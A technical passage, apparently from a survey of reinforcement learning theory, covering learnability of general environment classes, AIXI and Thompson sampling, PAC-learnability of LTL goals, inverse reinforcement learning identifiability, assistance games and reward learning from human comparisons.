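These results do not rule out fast algorithms for environments with more structure. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) presents one for deterministic transitions when the values of every policy, not just the optimal one, are linear in the features. Researchers have largely not explored how much computation learning takes under this assumption when transitions are random.

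## Which classes of environments and goals can be learned at all

Most of the guarantees so far rely on structure, such as a limited number of states, revealing observations, or values of a known form. In the most general setting, the next observation and reward can depend on the agent's whole history. No history repeats, because each one is longer than the last, so the agent can't learn by counting transitions. It can still learn if it has a list of candidate environments, or models, and one of them is the true environment.

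### Testing models by the rewards they predict

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm for a list of N arbitrary environments. They called it MERL, for Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning. It judges each model by the total reward it predicts and ignores individual transitions:

1. Work out the best policy for each surviving model. Among these policies, find the one whose value two surviving models disagree about most.
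2. If they disagree by more than ε/4, follow that policy for long enough to collect nearly all of its discounted reward. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this takes about 438 steps.
3. Compare the reward with both predictions. Any shortfall from the higher prediction counts against the model that made it, and any excess over the lower prediction counts against the other. These errors accumulate over many runs and can partly cancel.
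4. Discard a model once its accumulated error is too large to be bad luck.
5. If no two models disagree by more than ε/4, take one step with the best policy of the first surviving model on the list.

As long as the real environment is still on the list, the policy's true value lies between the two predictions. At least one prediction is therefore wrong by more than ε/8, and the error of the model that made it tends to grow. The real model's errors average zero, so it probably stays on the list. Once the remaining models agree, a policy that is best in one of them is nearly best in the real environment.

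Suppose the two remaining models predict values of 60 and 40 for the same policy. One run is weak evidence for either model because the reward varies by chance. For an overall confidence of 95%, MERL typically needs 800 to 1,000 runs, or about 400,000 steps, to discard the wrong model.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps at which MERL falls short of optimal by more than ε is at most of order

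N / (ε²(1 − γ)³),

up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 models, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this is 10⁷ steps. The theorem's constants and logarithms raise it to about 3 × 10¹⁶.

The factor N is unavoidable in general. Lattimore and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the one for the simulator lower bounds, using models in which a different one of N actions is slightly better than the rest. But the bound can be far too high when the models share structure. For example, if each of 100 unrelated actions has one of ten possible success rates, there are 10¹⁰⁰ models, but the agent only has to estimate 100 numbers.

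Like the guarantees for R-max, this one does not count what the agent loses once it is in a trap. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some artificial classes, an agent therefore makes the fewest mistakes by entering a trap immediately. They attribute this to the measure, and MERL does not behave that way.

### From a finite list to every computable environment

An infinite class can still have a finite bound if a finite number of its models approximate all the others. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. If the class is compact under this distance, a finite number of balls of radius ε covers it. A modified MERL treats each ball as a single model, so N becomes the number of balls and the allowed loss becomes 2ε.

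For example, the robot's wheels might slip at any rate between 0 and 50%. That gives infinitely many environments, but nearly equal slip rates give nearly equal values. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, 500 balls are enough.

If the class is not compact, there may be no finite bound. Suppose that at each step one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and that the class includes every possible rule for which button gives the reward. For every agent, the class then contains an environment that always rewards the button the agent is less likely to press. The agent's expected reward in that environment never exceeds 1/2 per step, which is half the available reward.

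Allowing only computable environments does not restore a uniform bound. For any finite number of steps, a finite table can list which button gives reward after every possible history up to that length, and a program can contain any finite table. So for any limit on an agent's mistakes, some computable environment will make the agent exceed it.

### AIXI

The class of all computable environments matters because of AIXI, a Bayesian agent that considers every environment in the class. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of an ideal agent. In the usual version, an environment's prior probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

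AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not necessarily those of actions it never takes, so it may stop exploring before it finds a better policy. Leike and Hutter cite proofs by Laurent Orseau that AIXI fails to become asymptotically optimal in some computable environments.

The prior also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. For pure prediction this hardly matters, since changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. One of their priors, described earlier, deters AIXI from leaving a mediocre policy.

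Another prior makes AIXI completely indifferent. Suppose AIXI will press one of two buttons 20 times. The prior includes 2²⁰ equally likely versions of each environment, one for each possible set of steps at which the buttons are swapped. Every sequence of presses then has the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them. This prior is contrived, and a longer lifetime would require a new one, but it shows that considering every computable environment is not enough to make an agent competent.

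Earlier work proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including one that never does anything useful, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Whenever another policy acts differently, some environment in the class rewards the first policy's action and punishes the other's.

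Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no program can find AIXI's actions, even by revising its guesses until they stop changing. But a program can find the actions of a policy whose expected reward is within ε of AIXI's this way.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a small change to the Bayesian agent, gives a better result. It draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that in any countable class containing the real environment, the agent's expected shortfall relative to the best policy from its current situation tends to zero. The theorem covers the class of all computable environments, which is countable.

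In the earlier example, the agent gave ten-to-one odds to a world that punishes any departure from a mediocre policy, so it never departed. With Thompson sampling, it would draw the normal world about once in 11 times, try something else and find that the danger wasn't real. If the danger were real, trying something else would lose the agent all its future reward, but asymptotic optimality does not count that loss.

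The theorem gives no rate of improvement, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than time if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions.

### Kosoy's definition of a learnable class

Kosoy's definition of learnability is stronger than asymptotic optimality but weaker than a uniform regret bound, which is too strict for a very large class. A class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret, as a share of the maximum reward, tends to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. The regret may fall much more slowly in some environments than in others.

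Early losses count under this definition, so a class that contains both versions of Heaven or Hell is not learnable. A learnable class does not have to be compact. If an agent can learn any finite set of environments from an infinite list, it can learn the whole list by considering only the first n environments and letting n grow slowly with the horizon. The agent eventually considers the real environment, but it may need an enormous horizon if that environment is far down the list.

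In a learnable class, a Bayesian agent needs no separate rule for exploration if its prior gives every environment some probability. No other agent has a lower average regret over that prior. If the average is 0.1% of the maximum reward, the regret in an environment with a prior probability of 1% is at most 10% of the maximum, because anything higher would raise the average above 0.1%. The prior therefore affects how long learning takes, but not whether it succeeds. AIXI has no such guarantee because its class of environments includes traps.

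### When the real environment is not in the class

All these results assume realizability, which can easily fail. For example, an environment that contains a second AIXI need not be computable, so it may not be among those that the first AIXI considers.

Leike constructs a larger class that solves this problem for agents using Thompson sampling over it. In any unknown computable environment they share, these agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. The solution requires the agents to have compatible designs, and it doesn't help an agent whose hypotheses are too crude.

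Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a more general response. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities unspecified. In the simplest case, it is a set of environments, and it is true if the real environment belongs to the set. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value.

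The robot whose wheels slip more when its battery is low could use the hypothesis that every advance succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, whatever the reason. If this hypothesis is true, always advancing from the dock is worth at least 7.12 at γ = 0.9. The hypothesis can be true even if the robot does not model its battery.

Learning now means doing about as well, over long horizons, as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis. The robot need not match a policy that uses the battery level. This standard is weaker, and it can guarantee nothing. If the success rate might be anything from 0 to 1, the guaranteed value from the dock is 0. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't remove the problem of traps either, because two hypotheses can still differ on which button leads to Hell.

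### Goals that no finite sample can settle

So far, the agent's goal has been to collect as much reward as possible. People often describe tasks in other ways, such as "eventually reach the charger" or "never fall down the stairs". Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists first used to verify systems, expresses such goals as formulas with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". Every infinite history either satisfies or violates a given formula, and the agent tries to maximize the probability of satisfying it.

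Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a goal written in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable if and only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether the agent has achieved it. "Stay upright for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "stay upright forever" and "eventually reach the charger" do not.

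The proof uses two almost identical environments. In both, a robot has two buttons. Each press of one takes it to the charger with probability p, each press of the other sends it down the stairs with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which button does which. If the goal is to reach the charger eventually, pressing the charger button until it works succeeds with probability 1, while pressing only the other button never succeeds.

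Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and the learner makes 10⁵ tries. The probability that it sees the robot leave the room even once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If it doesn't, the buttons look the same and the learner has to guess, so in at least one of the environments it has at most about a 55% chance of choosing correctly. To be 95% sure, it needs at least 2.3 million tries. If p is 10⁻⁹, it needs 2.3 billion. The learner doesn't know p, so no fixed number of tries is enough for every environment. Simulator access doesn't help, since the learner can already press either button as often as it likes.

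The goal of eventually reaching the charger has no time limit, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance per press can decide the whole outcome. Discounting avoids this problem by making very rare events matter little. With γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 for reaching the charger, the right button has a value of only about 0.0001, so either button is acceptable if the allowed error is 0.01.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising as p fell, as the theorem implies.

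Developers can get around the result by putting a time limit on the goal, replacing the goal with a discounted version, or finding out the smallest transition probability in the environment. They can also have the algorithm report how close to optimal it can prove its policy to be, though in the worst case it can prove nothing.

### Goals that become clear early enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that a much wider range of goals is PAC-learnable, namely all those that are uniformly continuous. A goal here is any rule that assigns a bounded score to each infinite history. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps after which nothing can change the score by more than ε.

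Discounted reward meets this condition because late rewards hardly count. The goal "eventually reach the charger" does not, because two histories can be identical for a million steps and still score 1 and 0 if one robot then reaches the charger and the other never does.

A goal is computable if a program can calculate its score to any desired accuracy from a long enough part of the history. Every computable goal is uniformly continuous, and the learner can find a good policy for it with finite computation as well as finitely many samples.

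One example is the reward machine, a small automaton that tracks past events and assigns rewards based on them. It could reward a robot for entering the workshop only if the robot has collected a parcel since its last visit. With discounting, such goals are computable and therefore PAC-learnable, even though the reward depends on the past.

The proof cuts each history off after enough steps and treats every possible shortened history as a separate state. An existing algorithm for fixed-length episodes can then find a good policy. This shows that finitely many samples are enough, but the method is impractical. For the robot with three rooms at γ = 0.9, getting within 1% of the maximum score requires 44 steps. With six room-action pairs, there are about 10³⁴ histories of that length.

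Continuity is sufficient for a goal to be learnable, but not necessary. Yang and colleagues constructed a learnable goal that is not continuous, but they know of no similar goal in earlier work. They conjecture that the continuity condition covers most, if not all, of the learnable goals proposed so far.

### Can one number decide learnability?

In yes-or-no classification, a class of functions is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of cutoffs that separate "empty" from "full" on a battery scale has VC dimension 1, because no cutoff can label the lower of two levels "full" and the higher one "empty".

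Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that no comparable dimension exists for learning by acting, even in bandits, which are environments with only one state. The theorem covers every dimension that can be shown to have at least a given size by checking a finite number of actions and reward functions. All the standard dimensions, including the eluder dimension, have this property.

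An example proves that the dimension can be large even when the problem is easy. Suppose one of a million actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, so finding the right one takes about half a million tries on average. Now add an action whose reward encodes the number of the best action, such as 0.271828 if the best action is number 271,828. Two tries are then enough. The rewards of the original actions have not changed, so any evidence that the dimension was large is still valid.

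Brukhim and colleagues also construct a class in which two tries are enough to find the best action, but no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless NP = RP.

For some infinite classes, standard mathematics cannot settle whether learning is possible. Brukhim and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Hanneke and Yang about a class of bandits with exact rewards. Whether that class is learnable depends on the size of the infinite set of real numbers, which the standard axioms of set theory do not determine. The theorem about dimensions does not depend on this size, since it holds even for finite classes.

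Both results assume the learner sees rewards without noise. With random noise of standard deviation 1, reading six digits from the extra action's reward would take around 10¹² tries, far more than testing all million actions.

Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) showed in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* that the fractional covering number determines whether a class of noisy bandits can be learned. To define it, suppose the learner draws one action at random without knowing which environment in the class it faces. It sets the probability of each action so that, in the worst environment for those probabilities, its chance of drawing an action within ε of the best is as high as possible. The fractional covering number is 1 divided by that chance. If only one of a million actions gives a reward, and it could be any of them, the number is a million.

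With normally distributed noise, a class of bandits is learnable exactly when its fractional covering number is finite for every ε above zero. The number of tries needed is at least of the order of the logarithm of the covering number and at most of the order of the covering number divided by ε². For a million actions and ε = 0.1, that means between about 14 and 100,000,000 tries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the upper bound. Some classes are close to the lower bound and others to the upper, so the fractional covering number alone cannot narrow the range. Chen, Foster and colleagues narrow it considerably for some classes by combining the covering number with the decision-estimation coefficient.

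The two 40-step locks from the previous section illustrate the problem. If each policy counts as one action, the fractional covering number is about 10¹² for both the lock without a display and the lock with the unreliable light, because only one of the 2⁴⁰ possible sequences of choices opens each lock. Opening the first takes on the order of 10¹² episodes, but 13,400 are enough for the second.

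## Inferring the reward function from behaviour

So far, the learner has either observed its rewards or been given its goal. When a person hasn't stated their goal, their behaviour is often the main evidence for it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for the reward functions that would make that policy optimal.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions three reasons to learn a person's reward function rather than copy their policy, even though copying would be simpler. A copy is at best as good as the person, it may fail in a new environment, and a reward function can be easier to interpret.

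### Three rewards for one robot

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, a dock and a workshop. In each room it can stay or go to the other room, and both actions always work. An observer sees that it always goes from the dock to the workshop and then stays there. With γ = 0.9, each of these reward functions makes that policy optimal:

| Reward function | Go to workshop | Stay in dock | Stay in workshop | Leave workshop | Value of dock | Value of workshop |
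|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for being in the workshop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Pay the same everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Pay for entering, fine for leaving | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0 |

The constant reward fits because it makes every policy optimal. Potential shaping turns the workshop reward into the entry reward. It assigns each state an arbitrary number, called its potential, then adds γ times the next state's potential to every reward and subtracts the current state's potential. Here the potentials are 0 for the dock and 10 for the workshop. Over a whole run, the added amounts cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so the total reward from that state changes by the same amount for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping always preserves the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability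 in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result to other ways of computing a policy.

The observer already knows the robot's whole policy, so watching it for longer doesn't help. The true reward function therefore can't be identified, even from infinite data.

### Estimating every reward that fits

One response is to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the observed policy optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give its form for discounted problems. A reward function fits exactly when one can write it as

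r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state) − G(s, a).

V can be any number for each state. G is the loss from taking an action once and then returning to the expert's policy. It is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. In the example, the workshop and entry rewards both have G = 0.9 for the two actions the robot avoids, and differ only in V. The constant reward has G = 0 everywhere.

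In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) show that estimating the set of reward functions under which the expert's behaviour is optimal is a well-posed problem, because small errors in the transition function cause only small errors in the set. Two sets are within ε of each other if every reward function in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε for every state, action and step. For example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, an episode has 100 steps, and the learner knows which actions the expert takes. If the absolute errors in each row of the transition table add up to at most 0.001, the estimated set is within 0.18 of the true one.

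A small error in estimating where actions lead can greatly change the set of rewards that explain the expert's behaviour if the learner allows only some kinds of reward. Suppose two actions each lead to either the workshop or the dock, and the expert picks the one that reaches the workshop 50.1% of the time over the one that reaches it 50% of the time. If rewards depend only on the room, the workshop's reward must be at least as high as the dock's. Estimating the 50.1% as 49.9% reverses that conclusion. If rewards can also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the chosen action explains the choice even with the wrong estimate, so the set hardly changes.

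With simulator access and transitions that may differ at each step, Metelli and colleagues prove that learning the set takes a number of samples of order

H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²,

and that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For 100 states, 10 actions, 100 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the formula gives about 10¹³. With the constants and logarithms in the two theorems, the worst case lies somewhere between 2 × 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ samples.

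The S inside the brackets appears because the learner must be accurate for every reward function at once. The distance between two sets depends on the reward function for which they differ most, and that function's values may be arranged so that all the errors in a row add up. The learner therefore has to estimate whole rows, so the number of samples scales with S²A, as it does for learning a full model.

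The lower bound uses an example like the one for reward-free exploration, where the learner has to work out each action's whole pattern of slightly unequal probabilities.

### Experts in different circumstances

Most results on recovering a single reward function assume that the expert makes mistakes in a known way. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) assume that experts maximize reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, with a known weight λ. Such experts take better actions more often, and the frequencies show how much better those actions are. If a robot leaves the dock 71% of the time and λ = 1, leaving is worth ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9, more than staying.

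This determines G and rules out the constant reward, which no number of optimal experts could do. V remains unknown, which leaves one free number per state.

A second expert with the same reward function but a different environment or discount factor can supply the missing information. Each expert's behaviour gives a formula for the reward in terms of that expert's unknown V. Setting the two formulas equal gives SA equations with 2S unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so one unknown always remains free. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1, which is the highest rank it can have.

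In the two rooms, a second robot with γ = 0.5 is enough to tell the two rewards apart. At γ = 0.9, a wrong action lowers the return by 0.9 under both the workshop reward and the entry reward. At γ = 0.5, it lowers the return by 0.5 under the workshop reward and 4.5 under the entry reward (leaving out the bonus for randomness), so the second robot would make far more mistakes under the workshop reward.

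Rolland and colleagues also tested a grid of 100 squares in which a random move sometimes replaced the chosen one. Two experts, one facing random moves 40% of the time and the other 20%, were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Two experts in the same grid with different discount factors were also enough.

They also prove that no number of experts can identify the reward function if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Adding any reward that depends only on the weather would not change anyone's behaviour, because no action affects the weather.

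Restricting the form of the reward function can make it identifiable when the experts' behaviour alone does not determine it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, productivity varies independently of what the firm does. The equations from two experts had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the data determined all three weights exactly. This relies on realizability, the assumption that the true reward has this form. The method would return weights even if the firm's reward depended on something else.

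### When the remaining rewards agree

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The unknown amount for the weather is therefore harmless, but the constant reward is not, because it makes staying in the dock optimal too.

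The entry reward passes this test in the original building but can fail in a new one. Suppose the workshop door sticks, so that half the attempts to enter fail. The entry reward is 9 for each attempt, whether or not the door opens, and −9 for leaving the workshop. The robot needs two attempts on average to get back inside, so its best policy under this reward is to keep leaving and re-entering. If the true reward is 1 per step in the workshop, this policy has a value of 3.8 for a robot that starts there, instead of 10. Leaving becomes the best policy when the door sticks more than one time in nine.

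Shaping would have been safe if the added reward had depended on the room the robot actually reached. Instead, the entry reward is based on how the old door behaved.

Rolland and colleagues show that every reward function that fits the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a new environment if and only if observing another expert there would not narrow the set of fitting functions. They tested this on a grid with wind that blows independently of the agent. The reward function was not identifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, a fifth did not narrow the set further, and the recovered reward produced an optimal policy under a new pattern.

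An inferred reward function can also lead an agent to the wrong policy if the agent discounts the future differently from the person. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people whose discounting is non-exponential, for example because they plan only a few steps ahead. Unless the person and the agent discount the future identically over every time span that can occur, some environments have two reward functions that explain the person's behaviour equally well but lead the agent to different policies.

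### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A reward function is either in the feasible set or outside it, so the set is sensitive to single actions. Suppose a person faces one of a million equally likely situations and chooses between two actions. The first is worth θ in every situation, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and the second is worth 0. If the person always takes the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If the person takes the second action in just one situation, only θ = 0 fits.

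A learner therefore has to check all one million situations to be sure of the feasible set. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) use this example to prove that learning the set can take at least S observations of the expert, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

One proposal is to measure how much the demonstrator would lose under a candidate reward function, compared with an optimal policy. In one example, a single exception produces an average loss of only θ/1,000,000. In another, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. The feasible set excludes both a reward function that gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1 and one that gives them 0 and 1, but by this measure the first is wrong by only 0.01 and the second by 1.

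To test a candidate reward function, the learner first explores the environment without a reward function. It then calculates the highest expected total reward achievable under the candidate and subtracts the demonstrator's average. If total rewards lie between 0 and 10, 877 demonstrations are enough to estimate that average to within 0.5 with 97.5% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. When rewards and transitions are linear in d features, Lazzati and colleagues' method needs on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes to test any reward function, regardless of the number of states.

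The drawback is a larger set of acceptable rewards, which still includes the constant reward. If the learner has only fixed records that omit some actions, it can calculate only a best and a worst case for each candidate reward.

Knowing a limit on how much each demonstrator loses compared with optimal behaviour can narrow the set of possible reward functions. Suppose a professional racing driver takes one line through a corner and a test driver takes another. If the professional is optimal, the first line is worth at least as much as the second. If the test driver is also known to lose at most 0.1, the first line is worth at most 0.1 more than the second. Poiani and colleagues show that extra demonstrators help only if they sometimes act differently from the optimal one, and that they help most when they are nearly as good.

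Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the need for an optimal expert. Their method keeps only reward functions under which no demonstrator loses more than a stated limit. From these it selects one under which the demonstrators do as well as possible compared with a poor baseline policy. This selection rule excludes the constant reward whenever another candidate separates the demonstrators from the baseline.

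Demonstrators can together provably reveal what is optimal, even if each is far from optimal. Their skills have to cover enough of the task that any seriously wrong reward function would make at least one demonstrator further from optimal than the limit allows.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew a single shortcut. They measured how much the truly optimal policy appeared to lose under the learned reward. This loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method, which assumes that people choose better routes exponentially more often, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

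They also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. With all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, worse than chance.

Someone still has to supply the limits. If a limit is too low, the method can exclude the true reward function, and if it is too high, the demonstrations do little to narrow down the reward function. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

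### Values and mistakes together

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we can infer from a person's behaviour without knowing how they plan. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy.

A person who takes a muffin may like muffins best and choose well. They may also like muffins least and always choose the worst option, or have no preferences and take muffins out of habit. In general, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward.

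Observing the person in more environments does not help, because the same explanations are available in each. For any policy the agent adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps:

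1. Any such program can be turned into one that produces the person's policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than the policy. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and assumes a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Another gives no reward at all and assumes a planner that always produces this policy.
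3. Reversing the sign of the true reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given leaves the policy unchanged. This adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

These steps assume a programming language in which such changes are short to write, and one could design a language where they are not. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The third step does not depend on this conjecture, and is enough to show that a preference for simplicity cannot identify the reward function on its own.

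The reward functions that remain consistent with the behaviour include exact opposites, so they do not agree on what to do. Learning values from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how people plan, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

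Every positive result above assumes that experts are optimal, that they err randomly in a known way, or that their losses stay below a limit. Even a loose limit can exclude the opposite of the true reward function. Explicit feedback needs an assumption too, since giving a rating is also behaviour.

### Acting to inform an assistant

A person who knows that an assistant is watching can act partly to inform it. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share a reward function but only the person knows what it is.

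Suppose a person needs nails in half the rounds and screws in the other half. The person can sweep, worth 0.3, or tidy up, worth 0.2. The assistant sees this action and then fetches either nails or screws, worth 0.7 if it chooses correctly. If the person always sweeps, the assistant has to guess, and the two earn 0.65 per round on average. If the person sweeps when nails are needed and tidies when screws are needed, they can earn an average of 0.95. Tidying is worth slightly less than sweeping, but once both have learned the code, the assistant can infer from the person's action which item to fetch.

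*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. The person's algorithm uses the needs so far to work out a good pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, and plays the person's policy. It rarely changes the pair, so that the assistant, which learns from the reward after each round, can keep up.

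Regret here is how far the total reward earned by the person and the assistant falls short of a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, regret is at most of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms. If the two share in advance a table that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the bound falls to order √T.

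If each player has ten actions, the bound falls below 0.1 per round after about 4 × 10¹⁸ rounds, or 6 × 10¹¹ with the shared table, ignoring constants. If there are also ten possible needs, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies to choose from. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% in every game unless RP = NP.

The guarantee can be weak even after unlimited practice. In the example, it is 63% of 0.95, or 0.60, which is less than the pair would earn if the person always swept and the assistant guessed. In such a small game, they could try every pair of policies.

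The theorem also requires that the person's needs not depend on earlier rounds and that the person follow the prescribed algorithm. The assistant avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem only because it observes the reward after every round.

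## Learning the reward function from ratings, comparisons and faulty signals

A learner can infer a goal from people's judgements of its behaviour, rather than from how people act themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune language models, people say which of two results they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, an estimate of the reward function, to these comparisons. They then train a policy to maximise the estimated reward.

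### What comparisons determine

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 5 has a 99.3% chance. The learner looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate.

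Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. A person who prefers one answer 73% of the time might assign the two answers rewards of 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. Chen and colleagues note that in RLHF, a different constant could therefore be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the comparisons. These constants don't affect which answer to a prompt is best.

The comparisons must also link different groups of answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare programs only with programs and essays only with essays, the data give no basis for comparing a program's reward with an essay's.

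When rewards are learned from comparisons, the size of the difference in reward between two answers is inferred entirely from how often people choose the worse one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* warns that what comparisons identify depends heavily on the exact form of this noise. If someone never makes a mistake, their choices reveal only a ranking. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 for three results then fit those choices as well as 0, 9 and 10, but only the second set makes the middle result better than a coin toss between the best and the worst.

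People may also disagree more about some answers than about others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore gives each answer an average reward and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. Adding ratings against two fixed marks makes it possible to determine both. Suppose "acceptable" is 0 and "excellent" is 1. If 84% of people rate an answer above the lower mark and 16% rate it above the higher one, and opinions follow a normal distribution, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

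People who like one answer may tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that infinitely many patterns of such correlations produce the same pairwise preferences.

The learner also has to make an assumption about what people are judging. For example, a person might compare two short clips of the robot with three rooms. In the first, the robot starts in the workshop and retreats, which earns 1. In the second, it starts in the dock and advances, which earns 0. Someone who judges the reward in each clip prefers the first, but someone who judges the robot's decisions prefers the second. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) studies how such differences change the reward function that a learner infers. A learner that makes the wrong assumption about what people are judging can infer the wrong reward function even from an unlimited number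 of comparisons.

### How many comparisons it takes

If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the number of comparisons needed to learn the reward function grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. For a reward function with d adjustable parameters, this logarithm is roughly proportional to d. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses a bound of this kind. With a million candidates, rewards between 0 and 1, and 10,000 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities are typically off by at most 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The error in the reward differences is then at most about 0.2.

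This error is an average over the pairs that people compared. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with four actions in which a small average error is not enough to find the best action. One can picture the actions as answers, long or short, with or without a source. Being long lowers the reward by 1 and having a source raises it by 0.1, so the best answer is short and has a source.

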